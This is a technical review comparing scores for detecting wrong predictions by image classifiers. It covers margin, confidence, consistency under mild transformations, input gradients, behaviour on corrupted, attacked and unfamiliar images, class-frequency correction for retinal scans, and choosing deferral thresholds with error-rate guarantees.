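The most direct check is to compare predictions with nearly equal margins. This can be done by sorting the test predictions by margin, dividing them into ten bins of equal size, and computing the AUROC of the sensitivity score within each bin. If the average AUROC, excluding bins with only a handful of errors, is near 0.5, sensitivity adds little once the margin is known.

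Equal margins don't guarantee equal logits when there are more than two classes, because the margin depends only on the top two. The margin also varies within each bin, so a score that only tracks the margin can still have an AUROC slightly above 0.5. Computing the margin's own AUROC within the bins shows how large this effect could be.

A developer can also fit two models that predict whether an answer is correct, one from confidence alone and one from confidence plus the sensitivity score. To keep the comparison fair, cross-validation splits the labelled predictions into, say, five parts, fits each model on four and scores the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been held out once. If the second model's AUROC is no higher, the sensitivity score isn't worth computing. The confidence-only model should include more than one summary of the logits, such as MSP and the margin together.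 Otherwise the sensitivity score may appear to add information that was already in the logits.

*Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) describes a more flexible version. A small neural network predicts errors from the logits for the original image, sorted from largest to smallest so that its predictions depend on the shape of the output and not on which class won. A second version also receives the logits for five altered copies of the image, with the classes in the same order. Comparing the two versions would show what the copies add.

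Developers need to fit or test the combination because a signal can differ between correct and wrong predictions and still make the combined score worse. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), the standardised distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class averaged 0.558 for correct predictions and 0.714 for wrong ones, but a score combining this distance with confidence and entropy ranked errors less well than confidence alone. Shin and Kim's distance to training examples did improve on MSP, but the gain was larger for networks whose MSP ranked ordinary ImageNet predictions poorly, so developers can't assume that a result from another network will hold for theirs.

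It also helps to test high-confidence predictions separately, for example those with an MSP of at least 0.90, because they include the errors that a user relying on MSP would accept. Confidence still varies between 0.90 and 1, so a sensitivity score's AUROC above 0.5 may only reflect that variation. The score should therefore be judged by whether its AUROC exceeds the margin's on the same predictions.

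### Results on unperturbed images

Kalita and Singh first compared the scores individually, then ran all three checks. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting mistakes on unaltered test images. The last column shows how often the consistency score beat MSP.

| Networks | MSP | Margin | Consistency score | Label stability | Consistency ahead of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 | 0 of 16 network–dataset pairs |
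| Pretrained vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 | 6 of 36 runs |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 3 of 42 runs |
| Mixed collection | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 | 0 of 39 runs |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 0.854 | not given | 0.786 | 0.678 | 0 of 36 runs |

For the pretrained convolutional networks, the consistency score trailed MSP by 0.057 (95% interval for the difference −0.073 to −0.043). The gap was about 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and the retinal scans and about 0.03 on the other two datasets. The consistency score also had a worse area under the risk-coverage curve, at 0.071 against 0.055 for MSP.

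The transformers' six wins were all on STL-10, where the consistency score still trailed the margin. The gap was smallest for the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10. Ensembling made almost no difference, with the MSP reaching an AUROC of 0.851 for a single last layer and 0.854 for the ensemble. This result may not hold for ensembles of independently trained networks.

A different baseline could have hidden these results. On the pretrained convolutional networks, the consistency score beat the energy score by 0.034 on average, although the interval (−0.009 to 0.082) includes zero. A paper that compared consistency only with energy might have reported an improvement.

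For the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, the consistency score's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.755 when the strength of all six changes went from the lowest level to the highest.

None of these comparisons holds confidence fixed, so Kalita and Singh then tested for information beyond it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the logit change, within bins of equal margin | AUROC 0.515 |
| Label stability, within bins of equal margin | AUROC 0.535 |
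| Adding label stability to a model with MSP and margin | AUROC changes by +0.001 |
| Adding label stability and confidence deviation to that model | AUROC changes by −0.001 |
| Adding label stability and the size of the logit change to a model with the margin | AUROC changes by +0.003 |
| Label stability, among predictions with MSP of at least 0.90 | AUROC 0.508 |
| Consistency score, among the same predictions | AUROC 0.692 |
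| Margin, among the same predictions | AUROC 0.773 |

An AUROC of 0.515 is a tiny effect. In the example with 200 inputs, it would mean about 68 correct predictions among the inputs like A and 66 among those like B. Even this may be partly chance, because the AUROC was above 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. The logit change was also almost unrelated to the margin. So mild changes moved the logits of correct and wrong predictions about equally far, and the labels that flipped were mostly those with small margins.

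However, the equal-margin test measured the length of the logit change but not its direction, and a change flips the label only if it favours a rival class. Label stability depends on the direction, and its AUROC of 0.535 is a little higher, though some of that could come from differences in margin within the bins. The test also skipped every bin with fewer than five errors. Each bin holds 100 images, so for a network with 95% accuracy, most of the high-margin bins were probably skipped, and the result mainly concerns predictions that are already doubtful because of their low margin.

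The test on high-confidence predictions covers the part that the bins miss, but a run had only 15 errors among about 600 such predictions. A score that ranked predictions at random would have an AUROC with a standard error of about 0.075 in one such run, so only the average over many runs means much.

The AUROC of 0.508 for label stability probably reflects a shortage of flips, since mild changes rarely flip a confident prediction. If no label in the group flipped, every prediction would tie and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show that a flip is uninformative when one occurs. Even so, label stability can't pick out the errors in this group, because nearly every prediction gets the same score.

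### Averaging the copies instead of comparing them

One score based on altered copies did beat MSP. Kalita and Singh averaged the network's confidence over flipped copies of each image and copies shifted by two pixels, a method called test-time augmentation. On the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP. The result contradicted one of their advance predictions, that no score based on altered copies would beat MSP on clean images. No measure of disagreement between copies beat MSP on the same networks.

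The average does better because it reflects the level of confidence, which a measure of disagreement ignores. Suppose a network classifies one image with a confidence of 0.60, and all three altered copies also get 0.60. Another image gets 0.95, and its copies get 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The predicted labels stay the same throughout. The consistency scores are 1 for the first prediction and 0.975 for the second, which ranks the less confident prediction higher. The average confidences are 0.60 and 0.91, which more sensibly ranks the second prediction higher.

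Averaging can also remove accidental variation. If the confidence depends slightly on where the object sits in the frame, its mean over several positions should be a steadier estimate than its value at a single position.

Kalita and Singh regard this result as consistent with their redundancy condition because averaging improves the estimate of the probability of being correct. This explanation is only partly satisfying, since the proof applies to any score computed from the clean logits and the changes, including an average over copies. If flips and shifts met the condition, the average could beat MSP but not the best score based on the clean logits alone. So either MSP leaves out some of the useful information in those logits, or the flipped and shifted copies contained new information. Adding the average to a model that already has the clean logits would help to distinguish these possibilities,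 but the paper reports no such test.

The gain isn't universal either. In the mixed collection, averaging only tied with MSP at 0.865, and the plain margin did slightly better at 0.870. The difference may be because CIFAR-10 networks are usually trained on flipped and shifted images, which would make their answers on such copies more reliable. The mixed collection does allow a clean comparison of the two ways to use the same copies. Averaging their confidence gave 0.865, while counting how many kept the label gave 0.742.

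### Results that favour sensitivity

*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) reports a more encouraging result. Its basic score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities for an image and those for its mirror image, which is 0 if the two sets are identical. If mirroring swapped the first two probabilities in the running example, the divergence would be 0.42. A second detector, a small neural network, learns to predict errors from the logits of the image and five altered copies.

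| Dataset and network | MSP | Divergence | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ordinary training | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| STL-10, trained partly on attacked images | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary training | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, trained partly on attacked images | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.869 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |

The ImageNet result is probably not due to chance. The test used about 40,000 photographs, of which the network misclassified roughly 7,600, so a difference of 0.010 is several times the likely sampling error. The result also comes from a larger and harder dataset than any Kalita and Singh used for testing.

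But the divergence is partly a measure of confidence. For a small change and two classes, Sengupta and Anastasio's formula implies a divergence of about ½ p(1 − p) times the squared change in the margin, where p is the confidence. If mirroring changes the margin by 0.5, the divergence is about 0.03 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.0012 at a confidence of 0.99. So the score rises as confidence falls even when every prediction is equally sensitive, and nothing in the table holds confidence fixed. Kalita and Singh also tried a divergence between clean and altered outputs on the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, and it didn't beat MSP.

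The learned detector's lead is larger, between 0.027 and 0.055, but unlike MSP, the detector trains on known mistakes and uses many clean logits instead of one probability. Bahat and colleagues give no results for a detector trained on the clean logits alone, so we can't tell from their table how much of the lead comes from the copies.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich do show two photographs that behave like A and B. The network is equally confident about both, but its probabilities fluctuate across altered copies of the misclassified one and stay fairly steady for the other. Two chosen examples can't establish how common this pattern is.

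In a separate line of research, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) also find, in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, that combining robustness with uncertainty can assess predictions better than either does alone. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) defines this robustness as the amount of uncertainty a model could handle while still giving the same prediction, which is different from sensitivity to the input. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) explains that the idea comes from perturbing the model's joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of features and class. Perturbing that distribution is closer to changing a network's weights than to blurring an input photograph.

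### What remains open for input gradients

The case against sensitivity on clean images rests mostly on one 2026 preprint by Kalita and Singh. They tested many networks, but most of their images were small, and they used the large pretrained networks only as fixed feature extractors. They plan to release the code when the paper is published.

They also tested six kinds of finite change, which rarely move an image in the worst-case direction that the gradient norm measures. Two predictions with the same margin could respond equally to all six and still have very different gradients.

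*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) compares input gradients at similar confidence, but for another purpose. Some attackers try to work out whether a particular image was in a network's training data. The paper tries to detect "fabricated members", images that someone has altered slightly to pass for training images, by the gradient norm of the loss.

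| Confidence | Gradient norm, real training images | Gradient norm, fabricated members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90–0.95 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.95–0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 0.98–0.99 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

The fabricated images have smaller gradients in every row. Small differences in confidence within a row are unlikely to explain this, because even the most confident real images have a larger average gradient (0.82) than the least confident fabricated ones (0.73). An input gradient can therefore contain information that confidence lacks. But deliberately altering the images may itself have flattened the gradient, and ordinary mistakes don't involve such alteration.

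For ordinary mistakes, the evidence is indirect. Novak and colleagues found that the test images with the steepest gradients were mostly misclassified, but they didn't hold confidence fixed. The pixel step in *DOCTOR* comes closer to testing whether sensitivity adds to confidence, because it combines the margin with its slope. However, its gains were small, and the step size was chosen on the test datasets. Oberdiek and colleagues ran a similar test with parameter gradients and found no improvement over MSP for misclassified digits.

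Nobody seems to have published the equal-margin comparison for input gradients and ordinary errors. It would take one backward pass per test image to compute the slope of the margin. Estimating the AUROC within the bins to a standard error of 0.01 would require at least 830 errors, or about 17,000 test images for a network with 95% accuracy.

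## Testing the score on shifted, corrupted and attacked inputs

On clean photographs, measuring how a prediction responds to mild changes in the image tells us almost nothing beyond the model's confidence, because the changes move the logits of correct and wrong predictions about equally far. Kalita and Singh expected the measurement to be more informative when something in the image has already distorted the logits. Two images can then start with the same logits but end up with different ones after a change that undoes part of the distortion.

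Suppose a network gives the logits (2, 1, 0) to two grainy photographs, A and B, but the correct class is the first for A and the second for B. Both predictions have a confidence of 0.665 and a margin of 1, and no score computed from these logits alone can distinguish the error from the correct prediction. The grain has no effect on A's logits, but it has raised B's top logit by 2, so B's logits would be (0, 1, 0) without it. A light blur that removes three quarters of the grain's effect leaves A's logits unchanged but changes B's to (0.5, 1, 0), so B's predicted class changes and the error is exposed. Feature squeezing, a 2018 method for detecting attacked images, relies on the same effect. It smooths an image or reduces its colour depth and checks whether the prediction changes.

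### Noise, blur and weather

CIFAR-10-C is a standard set of corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, with 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. Kalita and Singh used it to test how well each score separated correct from wrong predictions by the 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10. The framework applied its six mild changes to the already corrupted images.

Across all corruptions, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.828, slightly below MSP at 0.835 and entropy at 0.837. The results varied greatly between families of corruption.

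| Corruption | AUROC of the consistency score, compared with the margin |
|---|---|
| Noise (four kinds) | 0.05 to 0.11 higher |
| Blur | about 0.04 lower |
| Weather and digital effects | about equal or lower |

Blur was the most useful of the six changes under noise, as the example with the grainy photographs suggests. A score computed from the blurred copy alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. It also did better than the full consistency score, so including the other five changes mostly made the score less effective.

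The overall result depends on the mix of corruptions. The consistency score is the better choice if most images are noisy, and the margin is better if most are blurred. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compares MSP, entropy, the margin and the energy score using one ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with 15 corruptions at three severities. It finds no clear reversal of more than 0.01 in AUROC between their raw values. But all four scores depend on the same logits, so this is weak evidence that a comparison with a score that uses altered copies would be as stable.

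Kalita and Singh found that consistency helped more when the network was more overconfident, which they measured as mean confidence minus accuracy. On the noisy images this averaged 0.38, which is the gap a network would have with 88% mean confidence and 50% accuracy. For each corruption, they fitted a model that combined the consistency measures with the confidence scores, and recorded how much its AUROC exceeded that of the confidence scores alone. Across the 19 corruptions, the rank correlation between this gain and overconfidence was 0.88. The corruptions aren't independent cases, since the four kinds of noise resemble one another and have both the highest overconfidence and the largest gains. But the pattern is what we would expect if the explanation is correct.

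Heavy corruption alone isn't enough for the consistency score to outperform MSP. On the pretrained convolutional networks, with six corruptions that Kalita and Singh generated themselves, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.815 for MSP. Adding the consistency measures to a model with MSP and the margin left that model's AUROC at 0.814.

### When the corruption is new

The gains from combining consistency with confidence came from models trained on labelled examples of the same corruption. A deployed system usually has no such examples, so Kalita and Singh also trained the combining model on other data.

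| Training data for the combining model | Test data | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of noise | Noise | +0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | Noise | +0.067 |
| Clean images only | Noise | +0.009 |
| Other families, no noise | Noise | +0.002 |
| Other families, no blur | Blur | −0.046 |
| Other families, no digital effects | Digital effects | −0.012 |

The result for clean training data makes sense if consistency adds nothing to confidence on clean images. A model fitted to those images would then give consistency little weight, and that weight would stay the same on noisy images. The loss on blurred images may occur because blurring an already blurred image changes little, so wrong predictions on blurred images could look more stable than wrong predictions did on the training images.

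A developer might try to get around this by switching to a score that includes consistency only after detecting that the inputs have shifted. Confidence detects the shift better than consistency does. Kalita and Singh built an alarm for shifted data, choosing its threshold on some corruptions and testing it on others. Its balanced accuracy, which gives shifted and unshifted data equal weight, was 0.94 with MSP, 0.91 with the margin and 0.72 with the consistency score. Such an alarm also doesn't identify the kind of corruption, which determines whether consistency will help.

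Confidence was also better for estimating a network's accuracy on shifted data without labels. The method uses labelled data to choose a threshold so that the share of predictions scoring above it equals the network's accuracy on that data. It then estimates accuracy on the new data as the share of predictions scoring above the same threshold. The estimates were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points with MSP and 12.4 with the consistency score.

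At least one combined score does transfer to shifted inputs. Shin and Kim tuned CANARY, their combination of MSP and a distance to training examples, on clean images only. Its AUROC matched or beat that of MSP on 379 of 385 shifted test sets, and was never more than 0.0002 lower. The gains were largest on naturally unusual images, such as paintings and sketches of the familiar classes, and photographs collected because networks often misclassify them. Unlike consistency, the distance already adds a little to MSP on clean images, which probably explains why the weight tuned on them also works on shifted ones. However, CANARY can't detect a shifted image that looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

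### Distance to the boundary on corrupted images

Few papers test gradient scores on corrupted images. *RAT* tests one that estimates the distance to the decision boundary by stepping along the sign of the input gradient. It used clean CIFAR-10 images for validation, so the method had not already seen the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions it was tested on. The method had a better AUROC than the competing methods on all 15, including the blurs, where the consistency score did badly.

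However, the method also includes special training, which makes small changes to each image that push correct predictions further from the boundary and pull wrong ones closer. This training changes which errors the network makes and how easy they are to find, so the comparison can't show what the distance would add for an ordinary network. The result also may not extend to larger problems, because on clean ImageNet photographs the distance had a lower AUROC than MSP on the same specially trained network (0.847 against 0.868).

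### Attacked images

An attacker tries to make the network confidently wrong, so attacks should be the best case for a score that doesn't rely on confidence. Before running this experiment, Kalita and Singh predicted in writing that the consistency scores would beat MSP and the margin. They tested the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with an attack that doesn't use the consistency score. The budget is the largest change allowed in any colour value, as a share of its range. The AUROCs measure how well each score separates clean from attacked images.

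| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Drift of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The prediction held in all 42 runs at every budget. MSP falls so far below chance because the attacked images get higher confidence than the clean ones. Reversing the score would separate the two groups almost perfectly at the largest budget, but would also reject the best predictions when there is no attack.

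The consistency score gets worse as the budget grows, probably because a stronger attack moves the image further past the decision boundary, where a mild change no longer brings it back. The score based on the drift of internal features degrades less. It uses the same six altered copies but measures how much the values in the network's last inner layer change, so it can detect changes too small to alter the label.

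An attack can fail and leave the prediction correct, so detecting attacks is different from detecting wrong answers. On a mixture of clean and attacked images at the smallest attack budget, the consistency score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.32 for MSP.

These figures assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who also seeks stability can defeat it, though far fewer attacks then succeed in changing the prediction. Geometric gradient analysis showed a similar trade-off. Kalita and Singh tried only one attack of this kind and don't claim that the score is secure. A better attack might avoid the trade-off.

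### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting wrong answers. A CIFAR-10 network has no class for house numbers, so it misclassifies every image of them. A detector that rejects all of these images may still miss the network's errors on familiar photographs.

Kalita and Singh tested how well their scores separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers (SVHN) and from CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like CIFAR-10.

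| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Label stability | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Consistency score | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Drift of internal features | 0.768 | 0.811 |

The consistency score trails MSP on both CIFAR-100 and house numbers. Kalita and Singh had predicted this for CIFAR-100, and had correctly predicted that the score would not beat the Mahalanobis distance or the energy score on house numbers. They had not predicted that a version using only the noisy copy would beat MSP on house numbers, which it did in 39 of 42 runs. That version was close to useless against the stronger attacks, with an AUROC of 0.061 at a budget of 8/255. The drift of internal features did best against attacks but poorly on these two datasets. A developer would therefore need to know which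 threat to expect before choosing the altered copies.

Following the input gradient gives small gains on this task. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) observe that a network's confidence falls more easily on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Their method, PRO, therefore changes the image in several small steps that lower the confidence, whereas ODIN's step raises it, and uses the lowest value it finds as the score. The AUROCs are for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

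| Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN | PRO with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.872 | 0.822 | 0.882 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.836 | 0.900 |
| House numbers | 0.915 | 0.846 | 0.924 |
| MNIST digits | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.910 |
| Textures | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.891 |
| Places | 0.889 | 0.851 | 0.897 |
| Average | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.901 |

PRO raises the average by only 0.003 and does worse than MSP on the digits and textures. ODIN does worse than MSP on everything except the digits. Chen and colleagues explain that ODIN's step gives false confidence to unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, while familiar images have little room to gain because their confidence is already high. The direction of the step therefore matters as much as the use of a gradient.

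They also expected PRO to benefit from a network trained to withstand attacks, since such training keeps the confidence in familiar images steady. The training raised the average from 0.921 to 0.950 when PRO used a generalised form of entropy, but with MSP the average stayed at 0.916.

*CUPID* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a well-trained network's parameter gradients nearly vanish for inputs close to the training data, so a large gradient suggests an unfamiliar input. But a small gradient doesn't prove that the input is familiar, because when the predicted class is used as the substitute label, the gradient is also tiny for an unfamiliar image that the network classifies with great confidence.

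*Forecasting the Past* (2026) replaces the missing label for models that predict how vehicles will move. It splits the path a vehicle has already taken into two parts and has a decoder forecast the second from the first, so the known second part serves as the label. The size of the resulting gradient measures how unusual the movement is. In one example, this score peaked four time steps before a collision. However, the gradients behaved differently across datasets, so a threshold chosen on one may not work on another. Unusual movement also doesn't necessarily mean that the forecast of the vehicle's future path is wrong.

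A score that is good at finding unfamiliar images can be poor at finding errors. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the distance to the nearest training examples inside the network had the highest average AUROC for finding unfamiliar images on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, at 0.922. Shin and Kim tested a detector of the same type on the errors of an ImageNet vision transformer across 77 shifted test sets. Its average AUROC was 0.494, no better than chance, compared with 0.854 for MSP. The two studies used different networks and images, but *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* also concludes that detecting unfamiliar inputs better doesn't necessarily mean detecting errors on familiar ones better.

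### Stable but wrong

A small change to a corrupted or attacked image can undo the model's error, but many errors on the retinal scans in OCTMNIST persist under every mild change, so no measure of stability can detect them. A ResNet-18 with ImageNet features classified 63% of the test scans correctly, yet it kept its predicted label on 91% of the altered copies.

Kalita and Singh describe such cases with a gap, calculated by subtracting a network's mean consistency score from its accuracy. For this network, the gap is 0.629 − 0.930 = −0.301. The gap also equals the mean instability minus the error rate (0.070 − 0.371), so it is negative whenever the error rate is higher than the mean instability. All 28 pretrained networks had a negative gap, but on the other three datasets its size never exceeded 0.070.

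One possible explanation is that features learned from everyday photographs don't suit retinal scans, so the network might give steady answers based on the wrong details. To test this, Kalita and Singh trained the ResNet-18 in several ways. The validation scans, unlike the test scans, have the same class frequencies as the training scans.

| Training | Accuracy | Label stability | Gap, test scans | Gap, validation scans |
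|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, 5 passes through the data | 0.629 | 0.913 | −0.301 | −0.128 |
| Last layer only, up to 30 passes | 0.622 | 0.917 | −0.310 | −0.124 |
| All layers, starting from ImageNet weights | 0.742 | 0.877 | −0.156 | −0.021 |
| All layers, retinal scans only | 0.753 | 0.953 | −0.206 | −0.078 |

The network in the bottom row was never trained on everyday photographs, but it has a gap of −0.206 and the most stable labels. Its gap looks smaller partly because it is more accurate than the network in the top row. When its accuracy was 0.620 during training, its gap was −0.331, slightly worse than the −0.308 of the matching network with ImageNet features. Unsuitable features therefore can't be the whole explanation, although each comparison of this kind uses only a single point in training.

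A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Retraining all layers of a MobileNetV2 shrank its gap by 0.158, from −0.281 to −0.123. Of this, 0.088 came from higher accuracy and 0.070 from a lower consistency score, meaning the network's predictions had become less steady.

### Correcting the class frequencies

The difference between the test and validation scans suggests a second cause. Healthy retinas make up 47% of the training scans and drusen 8%, but each of the four classes makes up a quarter of the test scans. A network that has learned the training frequencies will call a doubtful scan healthy. A slight blur doesn't remove this bias, so the network will make the same mistake on the blurred copy.

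If the scans within each class look the same in both sets and only the class frequencies differ, there is a simple correction. It adds to each logit the logarithm of the class's frequency in use divided by its frequency in training:

zₖ + ln(πₖ, use / πₖ, training)

The correction adds ln(0.25 / 0.080) = 1.14 to the drusen logit and subtracts 0.64 from the healthy logit. Suppose a network gives a scan probabilities of 0.70 for healthy, 0.20 for drusen, 0.08 for choroidal neovascularisation and 0.02 for diabetic macular oedema. After the correction, the probability of drusen is 0.57 and that of healthy is 0.34, so the prediction changes from healthy to drusen without any new information about the scan.

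Across 33 runs, the correction shrank the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, and raised the share of drusen scans that the networks recognised from 14% to 53%. The correction used the true class frequencies of the test set, which a hospital may not know. When Kalita and Singh instead estimated the frequencies from the networks' predictions on unlabelled scans, the gap shrank by only about 15%, to −0.224.

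The test set is balanced by design. If a clinic's patients resembled the training data instead, the correction for balanced classes would turn many correct diagnoses of healthy retinas into false alarms.

To check that class frequencies can cause stable errors, Kalita and Singh created the same problem in CIFAR-10. They removed most of the bird and cat photographs from the data used to train the last layer of a ResNet-18 and kept the test set balanced.

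| Bird and cat photographs kept | Birds and cats recognised | Their label stability | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 48% | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 9% | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

With 2% of the photographs left, the network misclassified 91% of the birds and cats but kept its label on 82% of their altered copies. Correcting the frequencies removed 80% of the extra gap. On the retinal scans, the correction removed less than half of the gap. The networks with ImageNet features had a gap of about −0.10 to −0.13 even on the validation scans, where the frequencies match. Kalita and Singh have no explanation for the remainder.

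## Choosing a threshold and deciding what to do with low-trust predictions

A trust score only ranks predictions. To act on it, someone has to choose a threshold and decide what to do with predictions below it. The system can abstain, which suits a phone app that can ask for another photograph. It can also pass the input to a person, or to a slower and more accurate model.

If the score gives a well-calibrated probability of error, the costs determine the threshold. Suppose a mistake costs €100, a review costs €5 and the reviewer is always right. Accepting a prediction with a 3% chance of being wrong costs €3 on average, which is less than a review. The two options cost the same at 5%, and above that a review is cheaper. Few trust scores are calibrated this well, and the cost of a mistake can be hard to estimate. Most hospitals, for example, can't put a price on a missed tumour. Developers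 therefore usually start from a review budget or a target error rate.

### One thousand predictions

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, of which 50 are wrong, and the threshold flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 17% | 1.3% | 5% |

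The threshold cuts the error rate among accepted predictions from 5% to 1.3%. But about five in six of the predictions it flags for review are correct. Although it flags four fifths of the wrong predictions and only a fifth of the correct ones, the network makes 19 correct predictions for every wrong one.

Review helps only if the reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the network on the flagged cases. A reviewer who gets 5% of the 230 wrong adds about 12 mistakes to the 10 that the system accepted, for a total of 22, compared with 50 for the network alone. A reviewer who gets 20% wrong adds 46, for a total of 56. The reviewer's usual error rate is a poor estimate here, since the flagged cases are probably harder for people too.

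A slower model used to check low-trust predictions can fail on the same inputs. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that cheap language models that choose among fixed options tend to fail on the same items as larger models.

### From a budget or a target to a threshold

A review budget is the easier starting point because it requires no labels. If radiologists can read 100 of every 1,000 scans, the developer computes the score for a few thousand recent scans and sets the threshold at the tenth percentile. This does not guarantee any particular error rate among the accepted scans.

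Flagged cases don't arrive evenly, and reviewers have limited time. If the system flags 230 cases a day and the reviewers can handle 200, the backlog grows by 30 a day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore makes the penalty for sending a case to a reviewer depend on the current queue, and includes a penalty for waiting. When the queue is long, it may be better to accept a borderline prediction that a reviewer would have checked on a quiet day.

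Choosing a threshold to meet a target error rate requires labelled data. The obvious method is to use the threshold that gives the highest coverage on the risk-coverage curve while still meeting the target. The data must be separate from the training set, because a network may make almost no mistakes there and nearly any threshold would meet the target. They must also be separate from the final test set, for the same reason as when tuning the score.

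In the earlier example of ten ranked predictions, a target error rate of 15% would mean accepting the top seven (70% coverage), one of which is wrong. But seven predictions are far too few to show that the true error rate meets the target.

The usual remedy is to require that an upper bound on the error rate meets the target. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true error rate at which the chance of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, is still at least some small probability, such as 5%. With that probability, if m labelled examples pass the threshold and all are predicted correctly, the bound on the error rate falls below 5% once 0.95ᵐ is less than 0.05, which takes 59 examples.

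That calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. Trying many gives luck more chances, and there are several ways to correct for this:

- *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Geifman and El-Yaniv, uses a binary search, which loosens the threshold when the bound meets the target and tightens it otherwise. With 1,000 labelled examples this takes ten steps, and each step gets a tenth of the allowed failure probability. A flawless threshold now needs 104 examples.
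- *ShiftGuard* checks 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and divides the failure probability equally among them. A flawless threshold needs 171 examples.
- Saeed and colleagues test thresholds from the strictest to the most permissive and stop at the first failure. The guarantee can break only if the first threshold that is truly too permissive passes its test, so every test can use the full failure probability, and 59 examples are enough again. However, the sequence has to begin with a threshold that accepts enough examples to pass.

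### What a guarantee costs in coverage

*ShiftGuard* shows the practical effect of such a correction. It trains a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and uses separate images to choose the version of the network, fit the scores and select the thresholds. The network correctly classifies 92.9% of the 10,000 photographs in the final test. The table gives the share of test photographs that each score accepts at a target error rate of 5%, for three sizes of the labelled set used to select the threshold.

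| Score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| MSP, entropy and feature distance | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Feature distance | none | none | 62.0% |

To be proven safe with 250 labeled images, a threshold has to accept at least 171 of them without an error, or at least 220 with one error. No candidate threshold for the feature distance or the three-signal score met this requirement, so a system using either one would have rejected every prediction. A worse ranking already lowers coverage, and errors near the top lower it further by making it harder to prove that a threshold is safe.

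The scores differ most among the most trusted predictions. When each score accepts half of the test photographs, entropy lets through 8 errors and the three-signal score lets through 34. At 90% coverage, the counts are 281 and 286. *ShiftGuard* suggests that noise in the distance reorders the many predictions with almost equal confidence, but doesn't test this explanation.

The guarantee is also conservative. Of 1,000 labelled examples, the entropy threshold accepted 846, with 15 errors. That is an error rate of 1.8%, with an upper bound of 4.0%. On the test photographs, the error rate was 2.05%. A looser threshold that accepted 94% of the test photographs would have had an error rate of 4.45%, still within the target, so the uncertainty from having only 1,000 labels reduced coverage by at least nine percentage points. All the results come from a single training run on clean images, and *ShiftGuard*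 includes no test on shifted data.

### Passing scans to radiologists

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (Sharma, 2026) applies the idea to MRI images of the brain. Sharma trained two networks, with five random seeds each, to sort the images into healthy brains and three kinds of tumour. The dataset has 7,200 public images, 1,112 of which form the test set. Each image goes through the network 20 times with dropout on, and the system averages the resulting probabilities and sends the images with the highest entropy to a radiologist.

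| Network | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy after deferring 5% |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 96.2% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 98.0% |

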